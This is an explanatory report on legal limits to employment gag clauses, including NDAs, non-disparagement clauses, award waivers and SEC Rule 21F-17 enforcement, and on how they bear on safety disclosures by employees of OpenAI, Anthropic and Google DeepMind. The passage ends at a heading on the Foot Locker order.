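# Legal limits on employment gag clauses and what they mean for safety disclosures at frontier AI labs

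## What a gag clause is and how the law can limit one

A gag clause is any contract term that stops or discourages a worker from speaking about the employer. American companies put these terms into job contracts, severance packages and legal settlements, sometimes to protect trade secrets and sometimes to keep embarrassing facts from regulators, journalists or future recruits. For a long time, gag clauses were limited mainly because judges refused to enforce the worst ones. Since about 2011, federal securities rules, state laws passed after the #MeToo movement, labor law and, most recently, statutes on artificial intelligence have added limits.

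Those limits matter at frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their employees may learn of a dangerous test result well before anyone outside does. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the older rules with fraud or harassment in mind. Whether they help a researcher who thinks a model could kill large numbers of people depends on the wording of the contract and the statute.

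### The clauses and their wording

The most common gag clause is the confidentiality clause, usually called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA. It is a promise not to reveal information that the employer treats as confidential. An invented but typical version for an AI lab:

> During and after employment, Employee will not disclose to anyone any non-public information about the Company's models, research, test results, staff or plans.

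Real gag clauses can be at least as broad. *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) reproduces an agreement from the outdoor retailer Cabela's that treats even "general know-how regarding the business" as confidential, whether or not it is marked that way.

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, even truthfully or from public information:

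> Employee will not make any statement, true or false, that could harm the reputation of the Company, its officers or its products.

A non-disparagement clause can stop someone from voicing a critical opinion based on public facts, which an NDA alone would allow. The technology company NeuStar used severance agreements that banned any communication that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" it, including communication with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. A former employee who broke the promise forfeited all but $100 of the severance pay (Moberly, 2018, *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*).

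Some agencies pay for information. The SEC gives a whistleblower 10 to 30% of what it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. An award waiver is a term by which the worker gives up any such money:

> Employee may report to a government agency but gives up any payment the agency might make for the report.

The worker remains free to report and loses the compensation for a career that the report may end.

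Other contracts impose a duty to notify the employer, or to get its consent, before reporting:

> Before giving Company information to any government body, Employee will inform the Legal Department and obtain its written consent.

Even a clause that only requires employees to notify the company is harmful, because it ends the anonymity that federal law offers to people who report to the SEC. The engineering contractor KBR went further by making witnesses in its internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews without the company's permission. Witnesses who broke that promise could be fired.

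Against all of these, a careful drafter adds a carve-out, meaning wording that exempts certain disclosures from the restrictions:

> Nothing in this Agreement prevents Employee from reporting a possible violation of law to a government agency, or requires Employee to tell the Company about the report.

This wording is limited to a "violation of law", as are the carve-outs that NeuStar and the brewer Anheuser-Busch adopted, which Moberly quotes. Such carve-outs offer little protection to a researcher who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

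### When people sign, and how many have signed

Employers ask for NDAs at hiring, during employment, and in severance or settlement deals, according to *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They may also ask for one in connection with equity, which gives them strong leverage when shares make up much of a person's pay. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, put departing employees' vested equity at stake. Unlike new hires, who sign before they have anything to reveal, departing employees often know exactly what they are being paid to keep secret.

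The best-known figures on how common NDAs are come from two surveys that Balasubramanian and colleagues ran in 2017 with Payscale, a salary-data company. Of 33,637 workers, weighted to resemble the US workforce, about 57% had definitely or probably agreed to an NDA, and another 8.5% did not know. In computer and mathematical jobs, the share was 72.8%. Of 1,855 firms, 70.9% used NDAs with all their staff and 17.3% with some, which gives the often-repeated total of 88%. The firm figure deserves less weight because nearly half of the surveyed firms had 100 or more employees, against about 2% of firms nationally, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did not try to correct for this. The worker figure is more reliable, but it is at the top of the Federation of American Scientists' range of 33% to 57%.

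Counting NDAs doesn't reveal their wording, which companies usually keep secret. Moberly used public-records requests to obtain 290 usable settlement agreements, which took eight years. All of them settled retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects whistleblowers at publicly traded companies.

| Term in the settlement | Share of 290 agreements |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality about the settlement and the underlying facts | 81.7% |
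| Non-disparagement clause | 64.1% |
| Disclosure only where a law or subpoena requires it | 60.0% |
| Award waiver | 43.8% |
| Duty to reveal any earlier report or claim | 42.4% |
| Carve-out for taking part in a government investigation | 41.7% |
| Carve-out for reporting misconduct to the government | 22.4% |
| Duty to tell the employer about later reports | 2.1% |

These people had already accused their employers, so the table is a better guide to what companies want from known whistleblowers than to what they put in ordinary job contracts. Still, every settlement needed the Labor Department's approval, and fewer than a quarter included an express right to report misconduct.

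The evidence for technology firms is thinner. The news site Insider reviewed 36 agreements shared by tech workers, and the Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* summarises the results. Every separation agreement of these included a non-disparagement clause. More than two-thirds of the workers were not sure what their agreements stopped them from saying, or whether showing the document to a reporter was a breach.

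### Three things a law can do

The mildest legal limit on a gag clause is to make it unenforceable, so that an employer who sues over it loses. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes this as the courts' main response to unfair or unlawful terms. For example, Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, found conduct that looked like securities violations and emailed confidential documents to a relative for safekeeping, fearing that someone would destroy the evidence. When Erhart later sued for retaliation, the bank countersued for breach of the confidentiality agreement. In 2017 a federal court in California allowed Erhart to use the whistleblowing as a defense against that claim, because the documents related directly to the suspected wrongdoing. The ruling favored Erhart but came only after the bank had sued.

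A law can also penalise an employer just for using the clause. The SEC does this under its Rule 21F-17, and has fined companies over wording that, as far as it knew, they had never tried to enforce. Without a penalty, an employer loses nothing by including a void clause. Wilf-Townsend cites research by Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia on businesses that kept using liability waivers that courts had already struck down.

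Finally, a law can bar retaliation, which means dismissal or other punishment for a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on what the statute says about its subject, who makes it and who receives it. Such protection can be weaker than it looks. In an earlier review of more than 700 decisions under Sarbanes-Oxley, Moberly found that whistleblowers won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to an administrative judge.

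A legislature can do any one of these without the others. In most American states, an employer whose NDA is unenforceable can still dismiss a worker without giving a reason. A statute that forbids the dismissal may leave the clause in place, so the employer can keep asking new hires to sign it.

### Why a void clause still keeps people quiet

A clause is unenforceable if a judge would refuse to enforce it, but most contracts never come before a judge, and the people who sign them tend to assume the terms are binding. Wilf-Townsend reports an experiment by Meirav Furth-Matzkin in which participants read a lease and then judged whether the landlord was liable for damage. They could search the web and earned money for a correct answer. When the lease did not mention the subject, 72% thought the landlord was liable, compared with 32% when it contained an invalid disclaimer of liability.

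Something similar happens with noncompetes, clauses that forbid a worker to join a competitor. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed more than 11,000 American workers. About 40% of those with a noncompete said it had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and the share was roughly the same whether or not their state's courts enforce such clauses. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees how enforceable their noncompetes were. The employees' beliefs and plans shifted, but unenforceable clauses still influenced their decisions about whether to take a new job.

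So ignorance is only part of the explanation, and much of the rest is probably the expense and risk of a lawsuit. Parties to an American lawsuit usually pay their own lawyers even when they win. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee who campaigned against NDAs, told Insider that people stay silent because of "the threat of needing to hire a lawyer", time off for depositions and the risk to their current job. deHaan and colleagues cite a survey in which employees gave similar reasons for obeying NDAs that might not be valid, and also mentioned losing severance and damaging their reputation.

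Most of the careful studies concern leases and noncompetes, so applying their findings to speech is an inference. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, makes the strong claim that the "mere insertion" of an NDA has a significant chilling effect on workers who might voice concerns. The direct numbers are rough. In a 2020 poll on Blind, an anonymous message board, nearly 40% of tech workers with NDAs believed the agreement barred them from discussing injustices at work. At least one case is well documented. An Anheuser-Busch employee was already helping the SEC with an investigation when the company ended the employment and offered a separation agreement with a $250,000 charge for any breach of confidentiality. The employee signed and stopped cooperating. The SEC later found that the agreement had violated its rule.

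If anything, a void clause should deter speech more than it deters job moves. A worker who obeys a void noncompete gives up a better job and so has a reason to check whether the clause is valid, but a worker who keeps quiet about a danger usually loses nothing personally and has less reason to check.

Even a well-paid AI researcher who consults a lawyer may not get a clear answer about whether an NDA is enforceable. Fortune (2019) reported that legal experts expected judges to reject many of Silicon Valley's broad NDAs, but that courts had rarely considered the question. The Tech Worker Handbook says NDAs do not bind where information is "manifestly in the public interest". The Erhart ruling does not support so broad a claim, because the judge weighed the bank's interests against a specific suspicion of illegality. Wilf-Townsend would penalise employers for clearly unenforceable terms, which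 would shift the burden of working out what is enforceable to them. They already have counsel and can spread the cost of advice over many contracts. The proposal is sensible, but an NDA that conceals a danger that breaks no law is not clearly unenforceable, so the penalty would probably not apply to it.

### Four questions and three example disclosures

To find out whether a particular law would help a particular person, put four questions to it.

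- Who may speak? Some statutes cover all employees, some only those in certain jobs, and many leave out contractors or people who have left.
- About what? The subject may be a breach of one body of law, a breach of any law, or a danger as such.
- To whom? The permitted listener may be a single agency, any public authority, a manager inside the company, or the public.
- With what remedy? The law may void the clause, fine the employer, or give the speaker a claim for reinstatement or money.

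A disclosure that fails on any of the first three is usually outside the law altogether, however generous the remedy.

Three invented disclosures from the same AI lab show the differences. In each, the speaker is a safety researcher who signed the NDA quoted above when joining the lab.

In Case 1, the lab has published a risk report on a new model. The researcher knows that the report omits the model's failure on one of the safety tests, and tells a government agency. The test result is confidential, so the NDA covers it. But the omission may be unlawful, for instance because it misleads investors or because a statute requires an honest report.

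In Case 2, the lab has published everything it must and has broken no law. The same researcher concludes from internal results that the model is gravely dangerous, and tells the same agency as in Case 1. The danger may well be greater than in Case 1, but an ordinary carve-out does not protect the researcher because there is no violation to report.

In Case 3, the researcher signed a non-disparagement clause when leaving the lab and now gives the Case 2 warning to the public. Trade secret law largely does not apply, because the warning contains no technical secrets such as code or training methods. The lab can no longer fire the researcher, but it can sue or try to withhold equity. The non-disparagement clause forbids the warning even if it is entirely true, and an NDA that covers "test results" may forbid it too.

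## The clauses AI labs have used

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used non-disparagement clauses, but at different stages of employment. OpenAI presented them to departing employees, who risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign. Anthropic put them mostly in severance agreements. Google DeepMind included them in the employment contracts that London researchers signed when they joined.

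### OpenAI's exit papers, step by step

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, which means that employees come to own more of it the longer they stay. Vested equity is normally as much the employee's property as last month's salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI's paperwork made it conditional:

1. The equity documents required a departing employee to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so a new hire had no reason to read the phrase as a limit on speech.
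2. When the employee left, OpenAI sent the release, in some cases with a deadline of seven days. Besides waiving legal claims, the signer promised never to disparage the company, for life, and not to interfere with its relations with investors, suppliers or staff.
3. The signer also promised to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach.
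4. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. A signer in breach also owed OpenAI for any damage it suffered, with no upper limit.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, exposed the arrangement on May 17, 2024, in a report whose central passage the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Several prominent researchers had just resigned, and outsiders were guessing why. Piper (2024), in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, explained that the guessing went on so long because no former OpenAI employees were talking, and the exit agreement forbade them to do so.

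The secrecy clause kept the other terms hidden. People who had signed could not warn colleagues still at the company, so the document surprised each departing employee. Outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence for contentment. Some version of the agreement dates back to at least 2017, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit and employees had no equity it could threaten to take away.

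OpenAI also pressured departing employees with a seven-day deadline. It at first refused to extend the deadline for one employee who wanted more time to see a lawyer, although it gave extensions to people who pushed back. When employees objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI pointed to its control over tender offers, the organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Employees excluded from those sales keep their equity but can do little with it.

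The agreement may well have been void. Contract law generally does not let one side add a new obligation without giving something new in return, and OpenAI was offering people what they already owned. One signer, who later worked at the AI evaluation organisation METR, got legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. That person had never expected to lose the equity, and had felt more constrained by ordinary confidentiality terms and by the labs' informal power over collaborators and friends. This is only one account, but it suggests that the equity threat may not explain every signer's silence.

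### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders would handle very powerful AI responsibly. The vested equity at stake was worth nearly $2 million, which Kokotajlo estimated at about 85% of the family's net worth.

Signing would have let Kokotajlo keep the equity, at least on paper. In return, he would have given up any legal claims, accepted a lifelong ban on criticism and agreed not to tell anyone why he had stopped criticizing. A single critical blog post years later could have put the equity at risk again and led to a claim for damages.

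According to the documents, employees who refused to sign the exit agreement would lose everything that had vested. Refusing would also free them only partly, because the NDA they signed on joining would still apply. Kokotajlo would be free to say that OpenAI's leaders did not deserve the public's trust, but not to publish the internal test results or plans behind that opinion. In the three example disclosures, refusing the exit agreement removes the non-disparagement clause from Case 3 but leaves the confidentiality clause in all three.

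Kokotajlo refused to sign, so he could say publicly that the choice had existed. OpenAI never cancelled the units, but he had to decide without knowing that it wouldn't, and a threat of this kind influences people while they are deciding whether to sign.

### What OpenAI withdrew

The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. On May 22, Vox published leaked documents that made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. Altman's signature was on the incorporation documents that allowed the company to take equity back, though this does not prove that he had noticed the provision. The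 chief operating officer had signed exit papers with the restrictive terms as late as April 29, although by OpenAI's own account the company had spotted the problem in February.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones.

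The release had an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper believed this exception covered the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic. If so, the heads of Anthropic may have been contractually barred from criticising OpenAI.

The wording of the letters also varied. In some, OpenAI said it was "releasing" the recipient from the clause, while in others it said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Unlike a release, a statement of intent leaves the obligation in place, so the employee has to trust the company not to enforce it later. The original agreement could be modified only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was uncertain.

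One person who left during OpenAI's nonprofit years was released from the non-disparagement clause but not from the secrecy clause. They wanted to announce the release, realised that this would reveal the agreement, and asked OpenAI's HR department for permission. OpenAI agreed, but other former employees may not have asked. About a week after the letters went out, an outside list named more than 500 former staff who might have signed, of whom five had publicly confirmed their release. Piper, who was in touch with many former employees, had heard of nobody in the ordinary categories whom OpenAI had refused to release. Her account is better evidence of how widely OpenAI released people than the low number of announcements, since most people had little reason to make one.

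### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

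Its argument rested on the gap between Case 1 and Case 2. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", the signers wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
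2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise those concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

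The first principle would remove the non-disparagement clause from Case 3, and the third would allow the general warning. Neither would clearly let the researcher publish the test results, which a company could call a trade secret. Only the fourth covers confidential material, and it is the hardest for a company to accept. In practice, the employee would decide that the other processes had failed. Some confidential information about a dangerous model is also dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting the model to help with a weapon. The signers partly met this objection by accepting that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. The letter had no legal force, so each company could choose which principles to adopt.

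### Anthropic's severance terms

At the start of July 2024, people outside Anthropic said publicly that it too had asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and that at least one agreement had barred the signer from disclosing that the agreement existed. A current employee reread their own contract and found no such terms. Both accounts could be true, because the clauses were mainly in severance agreements, which most current staff would never have seen.

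Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then said that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish called the terms standard but conceded that their routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and said that Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against a person raising safety concerns.

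Anthropic's version was much milder than OpenAI's, because people who refused it would lose an extra severance payment rather than risk losing years of past pay. The two were most alike in their secrecy, and McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about it. In October 2024 Anthropic put a version of the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public document on managing risks from its models. Under it, any non-disparagement clause Anthropic offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause.

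### The Google DeepMind dispute

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, headquartered in London, as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Liguori resigned on October 20, 2026, over Google's military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori objected to current contracts with the American and Israeli governments, not to the possibility that AI might someday turn on humanity.

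Liguori's contract included a promise not to criticise Google, with no end date. Liguori broke it openly in interviews with the BBC and others. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, records that Liguori had always been ready to be dismissed but thought that "being sued by Google is different". Newspapers had already reported much of what Liguori criticised, including Google's cloud contract with Israel and its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, so the non-disparagement clause matters more than the NDA for such criticism. The clause covers every subject, so it would also bind a colleague who wanted to warn about catastrophic risk.

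The interviews prompted other British staff to check their contracts, where they found similar wording. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The Washington Post made the dispute public on November 3, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of them telling the Post that the public "deserves to know" about potential harms and often finds out only when staff speak out.

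A Google executive told UK staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people after they leave. A spokesperson also said that Google had recently removed the part that extended the ban beyond the end of employment from its contracts for new hires. The company did not amend the contracts that existing staff had already signed. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that staff responded by asking for the words to be deleted, because an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they may say.

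Google's change to new contracts affected only the non-disparagement clause, and only how it applies after employment ends, as International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) indicates. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* overstates the change by describing it as removing "the NDA". Nothing in Google's reported statements allows new hires to criticise the company while they work there, or allows anyone to reveal confidential test results.

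The employees have the stronger argument about the old contracts. One told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." If Google will never enforce the clause against former staff, it loses almost nothing by deleting it. Keeping it lets Google try to enforce it later, under other executives or against a more damaging critic. Someone who relied on the company's assurance might be able to use it as a defense, but only after Google had sued. British whistleblowing law may also override the clause for some disclosures.

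Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) quotes Liguori as saying that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". Google's statement, which came after Liguori had taken the risk, supports this for former employees.

### What is public about current terms

No frontier lab publishes all of its employment and exit agreements. Outsiders learn about them from leaks, company statements and disputes, and know much more about the agreements at the three companies that have been through a scandal.

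| Company | Known non-disparagement terms | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed from standard exit papers in May 2024; most former staff released | Who remains under a mutual agreement |
| Anthropic | Removal from standard agreements began in June 2024; no enforcement against safety concerns | Terms of individually negotiated exits |
| Google DeepMind, London | Lifetime clause in older contracts; no ban after employment in new ones | How many people have the older contract |
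| Meta | At least one past severance agreement with a clause that Meta enforced | Terms for its AI researchers |
| xAI | No comparable document or company statement | Almost everything |

The Meta entry concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who published a critical memoir in 2025. Meta took her to private arbitration under a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, and the agreement is too old to show what Meta's AI staff sign today. But the case shows that a large technology company will sometimes enforce such a clause nearly eight years later, which is a reason to take the DeepMind employees' worry seriously. The lack of information about xAI is not evidence that its terms are generous, since OpenAI's terms were also unknown until someone refused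 to sign them.

### Why the companies used the clauses, and why they retreated

The companies have offered little defense of the clauses on their merits. Altman said the equity provision should never have been in OpenAI's documents. McCandlish essentially said that Anthropic's terms were standard. Google reportedly told the DeepMind staff that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and had internal channels for concerns, neither of which is a reason for a lifetime ban on criticism.

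TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes a Google spokesperson defending DeepMind's noncompetes as "in line with market standards" and necessary to protect legitimate interests, given the sensitive nature of the work. That argument does not apply well to non-disparagement clauses. A noncompete may stop a researcher from taking methods to a rival, but a confidentiality clause already forbids publishing them. A non-disparagement clause adds protection for the company's reputation. A lawyer who drafts such agreements defended most of OpenAI's approach as ordinary practice for people who receive equity, though not the seven-day deadline. Common practice explains how the clauses got into the contracts, but it is a weak reason for keeping them at companies that say their product could endanger the public.

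Publicity best explains why the labs retreated. OpenAI wrote to its former staff six days after Piper's first report. Anthropic says it made its changes nine days after that letter, and it explained them publicly only when outsiders raised the matter. Google gave its assurance to UK staff about two weeks after Liguori's interviews, although its "recent" change for new hires may have come earlier. No court or regulator had ordered any of these changes. A whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements became public in July 2024, after the company had withdrawn the worst terms.

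The law probably helped indirectly. When a company drops an embarrassing clause that a judge might refuse to enforce, it loses only the clause's power to frighten people. But relying on publicity means waiting for someone to take the first risk, as Kokotajlo and Liguori each did without knowing how the company would respond. Publicity has also worked only on non-disparagement clauses, which are hard to defend in public. Confidentiality clauses have an obvious legitimate purpose, and none of these companies has offered to give them up. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over its rules on sensitive information, more than two years after it stopped asking departing employees not to criticise it. For the researcher in Case 2, whose evidence consists of internal results, the confidentiality clause was always the larger obstacle.

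## The SEC rule against impeding reports, and how it has been enforced

Bad publicity made three AI labs retreat from their non-disparagement clauses. Other American companies have had another reason to rewrite their contracts since 2015, when the SEC began fining them for wording that might stop someone from reporting to it. The fines enforce Rule 21F-17, which took effect on August 12, 2011. The SEC adopted the rule to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created its whistleblower awards.

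### The words of the rule

The current text of *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), prohibits anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" over such a communication.

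"No person" covers individuals and private companies as well as companies listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Nebraska. A year earlier it had charged David Hansen, a co-founder of the private software company NS8, whose case Cooley PubCo's *What does it mean to impede a whistleblower's ability to communicate* describes. The rule therefore applies to private AI labs, and the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024 did not need it to be a listed company. The rule protects "an individual", who need not be an employee. The SEC has applied it to agreements with clients, investors and consultants, and on that reading it also covers a lab's contractors and former staff, whom many employment statutes leave out.

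"Any action to impede" can include conduct unrelated to a contract. After an NS8 employee raised a possible securities violation with Hansen, Hansen took steps to limit the employee's access to the company's computer systems, and the SEC charged Hansen with breaking the rule. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), the majority view at the SEC was that restricting a whistleblower's access to files is an impediment even after the person has tipped off the agency. This broad reading makes sense only if "communicating" includes sending more evidence after the initial tip.

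"Communicating directly" means without going through the employer, so a worker who must get the company's consent, or even notify it, is not communicating directly. Rule 21F-17(b) also lets SEC attorneys talk to any director, officer or employee who contacted the SEC first, without asking the company's counsel. They might otherwise have had to ask, because lawyers normally may not discuss a matter with another lawyer's client without that lawyer's consent. The rule's main prohibition has an exception for agreements that protect information from a lawyer's work for a client, so a lab's in-house lawyer has less freedom than its researchers.

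The rule covers only communications with the SEC. It gives no right to talk to a journalist, a member of Congress or another agency, so it does not cover the public warning in Case 3. In Case 1, where the lab left a failed safety test out of its risk report, the rule covers the researcher only if they tell the SEC.

The last phrase, "a possible securities law violation", lets a worker be wrong about the law or the facts. But the worker must suspect a securities violation, such as a false statement to investors. The researcher in Case 2 thinks the model is gravely dangerous and that the lab has broken no law, so the rule does not protect that report.

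The lab's contract could still violate the rule, because the SEC judges wording by what it might stop anyone from reporting. The NDA in all three cases forbids disclosing test results "to anyone," without exception. Under its reading of the rule, the SEC could fine the lab for that wording even if no one there had ever suspected a securities violation. The fine would not help the researcher in Case 2, because the lab could satisfy the SEC by adding an ordinary exception for violations of law.

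### Why the SEC needs no proof that anyone kept quiet

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in April 2015, against KBR, which had barred witnesses in internal investigations from discussing their interviews without permission. Some of those investigations involved possible securities violations. The SEC (2015) knew of no instance in which KBR had kept someone from talking to the agency. It based the charge on the ban's "potential chilling effect," and KBR paid $130,000. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* notes that the SEC has continued to bring cases without evidence that a company enforced its clause or that the clause discouraged anyone from reporting.

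The rule's text gives this approach some support. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement is only one example of "any action to impede", so getting a worker to sign one can also count. The SEC relies on the statute's purpose too, which is to encourage reports, and a contract can discourage people before anyone sues over it.

There is also a practical reason not to require the SEC to identify someone who kept quiet because of a clause. Such people seldom contact the agency, so under that requirement companies would face the least risk of enforcement for the clauses that silenced people most effectively.

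A few such people have surfaced anyway. One is the Anheuser-Busch employee who stopped helping an SEC investigation after signing a separation agreement. Another is a former employee of the investment firm D. E. Shaw, who at first held back from talking to the SEC because of the firm's confidentiality terms. According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, when SEC staff contacted investors in Collector's Coffee, the investors' lawyer replied that a confidentiality agreement prevented them from speaking voluntarily. These are a small minority of the roughly thirty cases the SEC has brought under the rule. They can't show how often the clauses keep people silent, because people who never came forward don't appear in the record.

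### Clauses that keep information from the SEC

KBR's replacement wording, as quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, shows that the SEC wanted employees to be able to report without "the prior authorization of the Law Department" and without telling the company afterwards. KBR also agreed to contact employees who had signed the old statement since August 2011. Otherwise, they could have kept following a restriction the company had already dropped.

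D. E. Shaw corrected its contracts too slowly. Its employment agreements barred employees from disclosing "Confidential Information" to outsiders unless the firm authorised it or the law required it. The definition included anything learned at work that "could reasonably be expected to be deleterious" to the firm if outsiders knew it, which would cover most evidence of wrongdoing. About 400 departing employees also had to sign a release stating that they had filed no complaint against the firm with any government body. They had to sign to receive deferred pay and other benefits, which were sometimes worth millions of dollars. Anyone who had already reported the firm had to either lie in the release or give up the money.

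D. E. Shaw knew about the rule by March 2017. That month, after the SEC had brought ten cases in about seven months, the firm emailed all its staff to say that no agreement stopped them from reporting possible violations of law to a regulator. It updated its internal policies to say the same and had employees acknowledge them every year. But it did not change the employment agreement until 2019 or the release until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) imposed a $10 million penalty.

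An employee leaving in 2022 would have been given a release tied to a payment, and might have only vaguely remembered an email from five years before. The case is relevant to Google's assurance to its DeepMind staff in London that it does not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. The SEC rule doesn't cover most of what those employees want to say, but the D. E. Shaw case supports their demand that Google delete the clause.

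From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients who were receiving a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a confidential release. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), clients could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it on their own initiative. This was a flaw because the SEC may not know whom to question unless clients can contact it first. Most of the whistleblower settlements that Moberly collected had a similar flaw.

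In September 2024, a broker-dealer and two affiliated investment advisers paid $240,000 over agreements that stopped clients from reporting possible violations to the SEC or state regulators (Foley & Lardner, *SEC's Focus on Whistleblower Protection Practices Continues*, 2024). Later that month, the SEC settled with another advisory firm, GQG Partners, over its non-disclosure agreements (Fenwick, *SEC Settles Seven Whistleblower Protection Actions*, 2024).

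### Clauses that take away the award

From February 2020 to March 2023, Monolith Resources used separation agreements that required departing employees to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC (2023) reasoned that the awards exist to encourage people to come forward, so requiring someone to give them up impedes reporting. Monolith paid $225,000. In setting that amount, the SEC took into account the company's letters telling former employees that they could still collect an award.

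On September 9, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies. All seven had used award waivers, and Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* notes that their agreements expressly allowed people to file a charge with a government agency. Two of the companies also had confidentiality clauses in their consulting agreements that the SEC considered too restrictive. The penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1,386,000, the amount Acadia Healthcare paid, and KSTP's *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* puts the total at more than $3 million.

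In January 2025, the investment firm Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, the largest sum connected with the rule, but most of that was for failing to fix known vulnerabilities in its investment models. The SEC (2025) listed the breach of the whistleblower rule as a separate violation.

| Case | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, April 2015 | Witnesses needed company approval to speak | $130,000 |
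| Monolith Resources, September 2023 | Award waiver | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw, September 2023 | Ban on disclosure; declaration of no past complaints | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, January 2024 | Clients could answer the SEC but not approach it | $18 million |
| Broker-dealer and two advisers, September 2024 | Clients could not report to regulators | $240,000 |
| Seven public companies, September 2024 | Award waivers | Over $3 million together |
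| Two Sigma, January 2025 | Whistleblower violation alongside larger failures | Part of $90 million |
| Foot Locker, May 2026 | Award waiver | $148,000 |

### The Foot Locker order

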